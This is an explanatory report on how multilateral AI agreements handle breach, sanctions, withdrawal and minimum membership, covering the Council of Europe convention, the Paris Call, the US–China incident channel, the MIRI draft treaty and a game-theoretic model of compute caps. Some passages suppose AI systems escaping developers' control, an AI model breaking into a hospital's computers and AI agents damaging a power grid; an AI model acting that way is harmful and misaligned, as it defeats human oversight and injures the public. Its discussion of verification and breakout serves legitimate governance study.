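# Enforcement, withdrawal and minimum membership in multilateral AI agreements

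## What an agreement between states must settle when nobody stands above them

A multilateral AI agreement is one among three or more states about how they, and the companies under their authority, build and use AI. The agreements that governments have made or experts have drafted mostly cover limits on the computing power used to build a model, tests of what a model can do, and warnings between governments when something has gone wrong. Within a country, regulators, courts and ultimately police can enforce a law on any of these subjects. States have no such authority above them, so they must settle among themselves who decides whether a member has broken the agreement, what happens then, how a member may leave, and how many must stay for the agreement to be worth keeping.

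### How a state comes to owe anything

International law starts from consent. A state has duties under a treaty only if it has accepted that treaty, and it accepts in stages.

Four invented states, Arden, Belmark, Corvia and Dunmore, negotiate a cap on the computation that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model. Corvia's foreign minister signs the text. In most modern treaties, signature does not yet commit the state. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signing shows a willingness to continue the treaty process and creates a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Lawyers could dispute whether rushing through one enormous training run in the meantime would breach that duty. Corvia gives its consent when it ratifies the treaty, which states usually do after their parliaments agree. A state that never signed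 can join later by accession, which, WIPO notes, has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then the cap may bind nobody. A treaty takes effect, or "enters into force", on the terms set in its text. These often include an entry threshold, meaning the number or kind of states that must ratify first. Suppose the four states set the threshold at three ratifications and Corvia ratifies second. Corvia becomes a party, meaning a state that has accepted the treaty and for which the treaty is in force, only when a third state ratifies. Reaching the threshold can take a long time. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024 and the European Union ratified it in May 2026, but according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed in September 2026.

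These rules of formation come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. It is largely a set of defaults. Negotiators can write almost any rule they like on entry, breach or exit, and the Convention's rules apply where they wrote none. If the four states had set no entry threshold, all four would have had to consent before the cap took effect. Much of the Convention also restates custom, the general practice that states accept as law, so many of its rules apply to states that never joined it. One rule that matters a good deal for AI is that a party may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. If Corvia's parliament never passes the statute that would let the government stop a training run, Corvia cannot use that to excuse a failure to stop one.

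Governments often prefer a political commitment, a declaration or understanding that they do not intend to be legally binding. Their intention determines whether it is binding. The title does not, because the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty covers a written agreement governed by international law whatever its name. Still, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations and taking on no obligations.

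Non-binding political commitments are attractive because they are fast. A government can usually make one without a ratification vote and leave it without a notice period. But breaking one is not a legal breach, so the other governments can complain or stop cooperating, but they cannot claim the remedies that the law gives to the victim of a broken treaty. Such texts sometimes become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not meant to bind states, yet its provisions have since become binding as custom. That took decades, and an agreement on training limits probably could not wait that long.

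### Why courts seldom help

The International Court of Justice in The Hague rules on disputes between states, and its judgments bind the states in the case. Its weakness is that it can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. They can do so in three ways: by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes about that treaty to the Court, or by making a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory towards any other state that has done the same.

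General declarations accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice will not help an AI agreement much. According to a 2025 United Nations budget paper, 74 of the 193 member states have made one. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* omits China and puts the United States in brackets, as a state whose acceptance has ended. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985. States that do accept the Court's jurisdiction keep exceptions. The Court's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* page shows that Britain excludes, among other things, any dispute with a present or former Commonwealth member. Nuclear disarmament, the nearest precedent for limits on a strategic technology, is even less encouraging. When Britain moved to keep nuclear disarmament cases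 out of the Court, Inside Story reported that the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council already refused compulsory jurisdiction on that subject.

That leaves the clause in the treaty itself. Over 300 treaties have one. Applicants relied on such clauses alone in 38% of the contentious cases from 1946 to 2024, according to Bonini's slides, *The International Court of Justice* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) finds that most cases involving the United States were brought under them. The four states could write one into their cap, but every state whose compliance matters would have to accept the clause in advance, knowing that it might later be the defendant.

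A judgment still needs someone to carry it out. The winning state can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto enforcement. The standard example is from 2016, when a different tribunal in The Hague ruled for the Philippines against China under the law of the sea convention. China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" (Browne, 2026, *China's maritime playbook for AI*), and China increased its pressure on its smaller neighbours. A court can still settle what an ambiguous clause means or give other states a reason to side with the winner, but it cannot make a powerful party comply.

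### What the agreements are about, and how a party would cheat

One unit for compute limits is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a model agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is usually called the MIRI draft, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work. The draft would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. This ceiling is low enough to rule out a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which they put at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

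An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, whereas FLOP measures the computation done. It equals the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. The MIRI draft would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A limit on unmonitored clusters delays a breach of the cap, as a rough calculation shows. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak at 16-bit precision, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second. They would reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, but would need 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about five years, to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A party with a data centre of ten thousand chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in three days.

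A state can cheat on a compute limit by hiding chips from inspectors, splitting one large training run into several that each stay under the cap, or declaring that chips are serving a finished model to users when they are training a new one. Much of this leaves physical traces, since large clusters draw power and the chips were bought from a seller.

Evaluation agreements require states to have models tested, for example for their ability to help with a cyberattack, and perhaps to share the results. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that a group of middle powers should make testing before release, and independent audits, a condition of access to their markets. A party could cheat in ways that satellite images would not reveal, such as submitting a weaker version of the model than the one its company releases, letting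 the company train on the test questions, or having its own testing body pass a national champion's model that should have failed.

Incident sharing is the duty to warn other governments when a model has caused serious harm or nearly done so. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that this may be the most that states can manage for now. A party can cheat on an incident-sharing agreement simply by staying silent, or by reporting late and leaving out embarrassing details. If it stays silent, its partners can't tell from the silence whether it has hidden an accident or had none.

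### Breach, sanction, suspension, withdrawal, termination

People often confuse these five events, which have different legal consequences. Corvia is now a party to an agreement that caps runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires each party to prevent larger runs on its territory, and allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice.

In March a Corvian company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Corvia has breached the agreement by failing to prevent the run. It remains a party with the same obligations, so another such run in April would be a further breach.

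In June, Arden, Belmark and Dunmore stop selling AI chips to Corvia. This is a sanction, a penalty they impose because Corvia broke the agreement. All four states still have to respect the cap. If the three had promised Corvia free trade in chips, they would also need a legal justification for breaking that promise.

The ban has no effect, and by autumn the three are considering suspension, which could take two forms. They could suspend all or part of the treaty towards Corvia, which would temporarily release both sides from the suspended duties. For example, Corvia's inspectors could no longer visit data centres in Arden, and Arden's could no longer visit Corvia's. Or they could suspend Corvia's membership rights, such as its vote in the treaty's council, while all its duties continue. The difference is large for a training cap, because suspending the cap itself would let Corvia lawfully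 continue the training that now breaches it.

Corvia loses patience and gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January. Withdrawal is lawful, and the treaty may continue without Corvia, but Corvia must respect the cap until the following 1 January. A run above the cap in July would be another breach, while the same run thirteen months after the notice would not. The other parties may still hold Corvia responsible for its earlier breaches after it leaves.

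Termination ends the treaty for everyone. Whether Corvia's exit terminates it depends on a clause the negotiators may hardly have noticed, which sets the minimum number of parties needed to keep the treaty in force. Without such a clause, the cap still binds the remaining three states. If the minimum is four, the treaty lapses on the day Corvia leaves, and the cap no longer limits what Arden, Belmark and Dunmore may train.

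### What makes AI hard to put in a treaty

These problems would arise in a treaty on any subject. AI adds three more, and the most obvious is the speed of the technology. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and a run at a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would deliver what today takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The cap would then have lost most of its protective effect. Diplomacy is slower. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback to the effort to negotiate a binding treaty on them. The MIRI draft would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would restrict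 research that makes training more efficient. Adjustable thresholds seem unavoidable, but they are hard to reconcile with state consent, because a state that ratifies accepts limits it has not yet seen.

Very few states hold the capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would likely gain a couple of years. Having so few states involved makes bargaining simpler, but it also means that the agreement cannot survive losing either leading state, and that the states best placed to punish a breach are the ones most likely to be accused of it. Browne sees no prospect that the United States and China will accept anything like arms control on powerful models, since China would regard it as containment. Scher and colleagues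 concede that the political will does not exist at present.

Finally, private firms do most AI development. A treaty creates duties for governments, and a company cannot join one or, ordinarily, be held to account before the International Court of Justice for breaking one. Each government therefore has to turn the cap into domestic law and then find out what its companies are doing, often from the companies themselves. The drafters must decide how strict to make the government's duty. If the treaty requires that no run above the cap takes place on a party's territory, Corvia is in breach as soon as a company there exceeds the cap, even if the government knew nothing. If it requires only reasonable efforts to prevent such runs, Corvia can answer that it had a law and inspectors and that the company deceived them. Breaches of the strict version are easier to judge, but governments will be slower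 to sign it. Responsibility for compensation is also unclear. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the Freiburg international lawyer asks whether the company, the state or both would pay if an unregulated model caused massive harm across borders, and says that the law has not yet dealt with this adequately.

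## What AI agreements say today about breach and exit

By December 2026, governments had concluded one multilateral treaty devoted to AI, and it had not taken effect. Their arrangements on testing, warnings, military use and chip supply are political commitments with no published clauses on breach or exit. Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties, but no state has signed one.

### The Council of Europe convention

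The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights and the rule of law. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024).

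The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, before it can enter into force. On 23 October 2026, the table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention starts on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if the four missing ratifications had all come on 24 October, it would not have started until 1 February 2027.

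The threshold does not depend on whether the countries that ratify build AI. The EU, Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed, and those five could bring the convention into force among themselves. The United States and Britain signed on the first day but have not ratified, and China has not signed. The lack of a requirement that major AI builders join matters less here than it would for a cap on training, because a government that protects its own residents from misuse of AI does some good whoever else joins.

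A party must apply the convention to AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, the EU through its existing AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Two parties could therefore treat the same company quite differently and both comply.

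The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because companies train models before releasing them, the only AI treaty governments have concluded would not cover most large training runs.

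If a party lets its police use an AI system in a way that another party thinks the convention forbids, Article 29 requires the two to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They can take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of all the parties, which can help them settle and recommend how to interpret the convention. The Conference cannot rule that a breach has occurred, and the convention neither sets a penalty for breaches nor sends disputes to a court. Most supervision is domestic, and each party must set up an independent body to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that.

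Under one clause, the Conference may restrict a party's participation in its work if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for a serious violation of the Council's founding principles on human rights and the rule of law. It can take similar measures against a non-member with which the Council has broken off relations on similar grounds. Breaching the AI convention does not itself trigger the clause, so a party could neglect most of its duties under the convention and keep its seat, though the other parties could still use the Vienna Convention's general rules on serious breaches.

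A party can withdraw from ("denounce") the convention at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the Council's Secretary General. Its obligations end on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. The convention doesn't need a minimum number of parties to stay in force, so departures alone would not end it for the remaining parties.

Joining late is harder, because a state that is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations, such as China, needs an invitation that every existing party must agree to. Every party must also accept an amendment before it takes effect, so a single government could block updates to the text as the technology changes.

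### Testing models and warning of incidents

Several governments have set up public bodies, often called AI safety or security institutes, to test advanced models. In November 2024, nine states and the EU linked theirs in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The members compare methods and run joint tests under a mission statement. No treaty requires them to do either, so an institute that stopped sharing its results would not breach any obligation.

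The network's work also feeds into a newer text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the commitments as the French presidency described them. Governments, developers and researchers would build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the network, and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They would strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of human control over a system. They would also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to disclose known risks, help qualified outside experts test their models, and build in ways to interrupt a model's operation.

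It is hard to say what would count as breaking these promises. Suppose a company that signed discovers that one of its models has broken into a hospital's computers, and tells the hospital's government three weeks later. It is unclear whether that would break the promise to strengthen early warning, since ABC Color's account of the commitments gives no deadline for a warning and names nobody to judge whether one came too late. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or system of sanctions. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, describes the text as non-binding. Unusually, companies signed it alongside governments, so the firms that would first know of an accident have at least made the promise themselves.

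It is not entirely clear who has joined. According to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four civil-society organisations. Global News also names Japan as an early endorser. ABC Color places Japan and Britain at the meeting, so Japan's attendance may have been mistaken for signature, or Japan may have added its name separately, since the text remains open to new signatories. Such confusion would be very unlikely with a treaty, because an official depositary records who has joined and when.

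The Canadian list does not include the United States or China, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* confirms that neither government had signed, nor had Google or Meta. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Beijing had confirmed in May 2026 that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American account calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence".

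The US-China incident channel is bilateral, but its terms matter because any wider agreement on incidents would need both states. Very few of those terms are public. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". The United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would be a narrower category than accidents in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other.

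If an American company's AI agents damaged a Chinese power grid and Washington kept quiet, Beijing would have trouble showing that Washington had broken its word. Washington could answer that the incident fell below the threshold for using the channel, or that it was still investigating. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would extend the dialogue to evaluations, but exchanging methods would not create a duty to test.

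### Military AI and the supply of chips

The least formal of these arrangements is an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that when they met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The public knows of the understanding because Bessent described it to CNBC. No written statement from the talks includes it.

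An oral promise between states can be binding if the speaker meant to commit the state. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, but it does not affect the legal force of spoken ones. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. Nothing in VOA's account suggests that Trump or Xi meant to commit their states.

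The larger difficulty is that neither government has released the wording of the understanding, so outsiders don't know what the two promised. An officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour is at least formally involved in each decision, but whether that satisfies the understanding depends on the unreleased wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make. Clear limits matter for breach too, since a government can't accuse another of violating a limit the two never set.

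The full text of the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is public, which makes it easier to assess. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that supply the chips, minerals and infrastructure behind AI or want secure access to them. Seven states started the group in December 2025 with an earlier declaration that AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes as non-binding. Ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

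Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration. The signatories recognise, affirm and declare a "common understanding" that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. The declaration never uses "shall", the word treaty drafters use to create a duty. The closest it comes to promising action is a resolution to establish working groups. The American government has proposed five, on subjects that include supply chains and security. The declaration has no clause on its legal force, but its wording and its non-binding parent text both suggest a political commitment. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some participants. That footnote could cause a dispute about scope in a treaty, but very little depends on it here.

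The San Francisco declaration mentions enforcement only of the participants' "respective policies". If a trading company in one of the ten states resold restricted American chips to a forbidden buyer, the United States could act against the company under US export laws, as it could have before the declaration. It could not claim that the company's home state had broken the declaration, because that state never promised to stop the sale. The working groups may well lead participants to help one another more in practice. A News cited a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign, but the declaration has no procedure for admitting them.

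The table compares the six instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force and status | After a breach | Exit | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force; one of five ratifications at the October count | Negotiation or friendly settlement; no penalty | Notice of three months, then to the start of the next month | 21 signatories; no continuing minimum |
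| NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes | Political commitment, operating | No procedure | Stop taking part | Nine states and the EU at launch |
| US–China incident channel | Political commitment of September 2026 | No published procedure; "incident" undefined | Stop using it | Two states |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Oral, with no written statement | No published procedure | Stop observing it | Two states |
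| Paris Call | Non-binding text of 9 November 2026 | No sanctions announced | Stop taking part | Six states on Canada's list, with companies and civil society; open to others |
| San Francisco Declaration | Political commitment of 15 November 2026 | No procedure | Stop taking part | Ten signatories; no minimum |

### Leaving an arrangement that has no exit clause

A state can leave five of the six agreements by ceasing to take part. Suppose Arden, Belmark, Corvia and Dunmore promise in a joint declaration to warn one another of AI accidents. If a new government takes office in Corvia in March, it can stop sending warnings without notice, a reason or a vote. Under a treaty requiring twelve months' notice, Corvia would have to keep sending warnings until at least the following March, and failing to send one would be a breach.

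Corvia does not even have to announce that it has left. Its partners would notice if it stopped attending a working group, but if it stopped sending warnings, they would find it hard to tell whether it had left or just had little to warn about that year. They may go on sending Corvia their own reports for months after it has stopped reciprocating. When a state must give notice, the others learn that they need to adjust, and a notice period gives them time to do so.

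Britain hosted the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the United States took part. In February 2025 both refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit. Olson reports in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the American vice president, JD Vance, complained of excessive regulation, while a British government spokesperson said the text had too little practical clarity. Neither government had to withdraw from anything. What they had endorsed at earlier summits stayed on paper, and no rule determined whether their refusal changed its status.

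Without an exit clause, a political commitment is easier for a state to leave, but a treaty is harder to leave because the Vienna Convention's default rule applies.

Informality also helps whoever convenes the meetings. An American official convened the gathering at which ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration has no rule on suspending a participant's rights, so a participant that fell out with Washington could stop being invited, without a vote or any way to appeal. Smaller states sometimes prefer informal arrangements because they remain free to leave, but such arrangements also lack the procedures that would protect these states from being pushed out.

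### The draft treaties

The drafts assume the opposite, that an agreement on dangerous AI needs binding limits and people to check them. The MIRI draft is written as a complete treaty. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the Council would carry out the monitoring.

That body would police the draft's thresholds of 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for training runs and its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters. The limits on training and hardware depend on each other. Inspectors could never watch every computer, but they could watch the few sites with enough chips to reach the training ceiling quickly.

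These limits are strict compared with existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and places extra duties on the developer. The MIRI draft would prohibit training at a tenth of that figure. It also covers matters that the political commitments do not address, with separate articles on the supply of chips (VI), disputes over compliance (XI), protective action (XII) and withdrawal (XV).

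One objection to the Council's composition is that a third state that joined at the outset would accept intrusive monitoring without having a seat on the Council. Every party to the Council of Europe convention sits in its Conference. The practical case for a small Council is that an agreement to stop large training runs cannot work without the United States and China, and two members can decide faster than fifty. But countries with advanced AI industries, such as Britain, France or South Korea, might reasonably ask for more than a promise of consultation before they let inspectors in.

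An earlier proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has a simpler structure. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. Parties would also prepare and test emergency plans, open new channels of communication, protect whistleblowers and commit to avoiding an arms race. An international agency would enforce the treaty, but the parties would negotiate its creation separately.

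That sequence would make the treaty quicker to conclude, because governments could accept a cap before they had settled the agency's powers, budget and voting rules. But if Corvia exceeded the cap before the agency existed, Arden and Belmark would each have to judge the evidence for themselves, and they might disagree. The MIRI draft settles more of this before anyone signs, which makes the negotiation longer and harder. Academic lawyers are still proposing drafts. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly proposed another model in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, in November 2026.

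Some governments want at least part of what the drafts describe. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the United Nations in September 2026. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The request includes no cap or penalty, but the American position leaves little room for even this. Trump told the General Assembly on the same day that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has applied the same limit to the talks with China, which in his view must not "drift toward global governance".

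### The dispute over non-binding commitments

Binding treaties are still far off, and the non-binding Paris Call has drawn criticism. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a specialist in technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents. He objects that it has no means of enforcement and no regulators to follow it up, and that the AI industry's voluntary standards have already failed. BetaKit questions whether the commitments can achieve much without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. A binding treaty among the same six states would have the same problem.

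Olson made a broader case against such texts after the February 2025 summit, where 60 countries signed a statement that she thought did almost nothing for safety. She wanted companies' earlier voluntary commitments to become requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. She also wanted a deadline for creating binding international law, and clear capability levels that would trigger further audits. The Paris Call of 2026 partly meets her demands on testing and publication, which developers have now promised to support. It offers a study of a possible mechanism for binding law.

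Defenders of non-binding commitments usually argue first that they can be agreed faster, and the dates support this. The Paris Call came less than five months after political leaders and AI companies held discussions at a G7 summit in June 2026. The Council of Europe convention was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the political texts, which were quick partly because they left the difficult questions open. But speed matters for incident warnings, because in an emergency two governments with a telephone line and no definition of an incident are better placed than two still negotiating the definition.

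The other argument for soft commitments is that they can become binding over time. States get used to working together, their officials develop common methods, and a later treaty writes down what they already do. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known example. For AI, the evidence so far is limited and mixed. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to ten in eleven months, and the Paris Call would build on testing work that the network of institutes had already begun, but Olson found the commitments of the 2025 summit vaguer than those of the previous two. None of the political commitments in the table has yet become a binding rule, although most are too recent for this to prove much.

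The two sides disagree partly because they have different alternatives in mind. Martin-Bariteau compares a voluntary text with the national regulation he wants. Canada could require companies to report serious incidents to a Canadian regulator without waiting for a treaty, then pass the warnings to other governments under the Paris Call. Similarly, the EU will carry out its duties towards private companies under the Council of Europe convention through the AI Act. A soft international text backed by firm domestic law may be sensible for testing and incident reports.

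A declaration that any signatory can abandon without telling the others is much less promising for a cap on training than for accident reporting. A government gains some safety at home by requiring its companies to report accidents, whatever its rivals do. If it stops its companies from training larger models, it gives up an advantage that a rival may take. It would want to know that the rival had stopped too, and that it would hear in good time if the rival planned to resume, but such a declaration assures it of neither.

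## When keeping an agreement pays without an enforcer

A government may keep an agreement simply because it would be worse off breaking it, given how the other parties would respond. An agreement is self-enforcing when this is true of every party. Whether a cap on AI training could be self-enforcing depends on what a government would gain by cheating, how soon the others would find out, and whether it would then be too late for them to respond.

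### The repeated game

Suppose only Arden and Corvia have agreed to the cap, and each decides every month whether to respect it. While both comply, each receives a monthly payoff, R, which includes everything its government values, such as safety, money and influence. If Corvia secretly trains larger models while Arden complies, Corvia receives a higher payoff, T. Once Arden finds out, it abandons the cap too, and each then receives P, the payoff from an open race, which is lower than R.

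The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to a payoff one month later. At d = 0.9, a benefit next month counts for 90% of the same benefit today, and a benefit a year away counts for 28%. L is the number of months Corvia can cheat before Arden detects it and responds.

If Corvia always complies, its payoffs add up to R/(1 − d). If it cheats, it collects T for L months and P in every month after that, which adds up to [T(1 − d<sup>L</sup>) + P d<sup>L</sup>]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

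R ≥ T(1 − d<sup>L</sup>) + P d<sup>L</sup>,

which rearranges to

d<sup>L</sup> ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is Corvia's gain from cheating divided by its loss when the cheating turns into an open race. The left-hand side is the weight Corvia gives today to a punishment that starts L months from now.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half, so detection must come within about 6.6 months at d = 0.9 and within about 3.1 months at d = 0.8. At d = 0.9, cheating that Arden detects after six months is worth an average of 2.87 a month to Corvia, slightly less than the 3 it gets by complying. If Arden takes seven months, the average is 3.09, and Corvia does better by cheating.

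A government with a monthly factor of 0.9 would seem very impatient. At 0.99, Corvia would comply even if detection took 69 months. But d also has to account for the chance that the contest ends. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a one-time event that could happen in any round and end the game. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. If the chance of its arrival were 10% a month, d could not exceed 0.9 however patient the government was.

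The result also depends on the states not knowing when the agreement will end. If both know that the cap expires in December 2030, neither risks later punishment for cheating in that last month. Both can foresee this, so the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In theory, a pause with a fixed end date is therefore weaker than an open-ended one.

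Arden must also carry out its threat. The formula assumes that Arden races for ever once it has caught Corvia, although both would do better by returning to the cap. If Corvia expects Arden to forgive it after a year, the longest tolerable delay at d = 0.9 falls from 6.6 months to about 5.1 months.

### When cheating wins before anyone can respond

In the formula, Corvia's payoff returns to P after detection. Suppose instead that Corvia's secret project gives it a decisive lead, an advantage so large that Arden can neither catch up nor retaliate effectively. Corvia then keeps receiving 5 a month for ever, compared with 3 for complying. Because punishment after detection can't reduce that payoff, a more patient government is no easier to deter.

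A mere chance of such a lead does a lot of damage. If Corvia has a 25% chance of keeping its 5 a month permanently, and otherwise falls back to 1, Arden must detect the cheating within about 3.8 months at d = 0.9. At a 50% chance, even immediate detection only makes Corvia indifferent. (This holds the chance fixed. In practice faster detection would usually lower it.)

So the delay must be short enough to satisfy the formula, and detection plus response must also take less than the breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the prohibited capability after it starts trying. A large data centre could exceed the MIRI draft's cap within days, but a single run just over the cap would hardly give anyone a decisive lead. The breakout time that matters is how long a state needs to turn illegal training into an advantage that the other side cannot reverse, and nobody has measured it. *International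 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that if verification works in nearly real time, a cheater would have to complete its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

### When the cheater endangers itself

Setting T at 5 assumes that a hurried, secret project leaves Corvia better off. If the project produces a system that escapes its developers' control, Corvia suffers along with everyone else. The table shows how much the payoffs matter, with R held at 3.

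| Case | T | P | Longest delay at d = 0.9 | Longest delay at d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 6.6 months | 3.1 months |
| Cheating brings a larger prize | 9 | 1 | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| Cheating endangers the cheater | 3.5 | 1 | 15.3 months | 7.2 months |
| An open race is more dangerous | 5 | 0 | 8.7 months | 4.1 months |

If T falls below R, Corvia has no reason to cheat if Arden complies. The problem is then confidence, since each state wants to comply only if it expects the other to.

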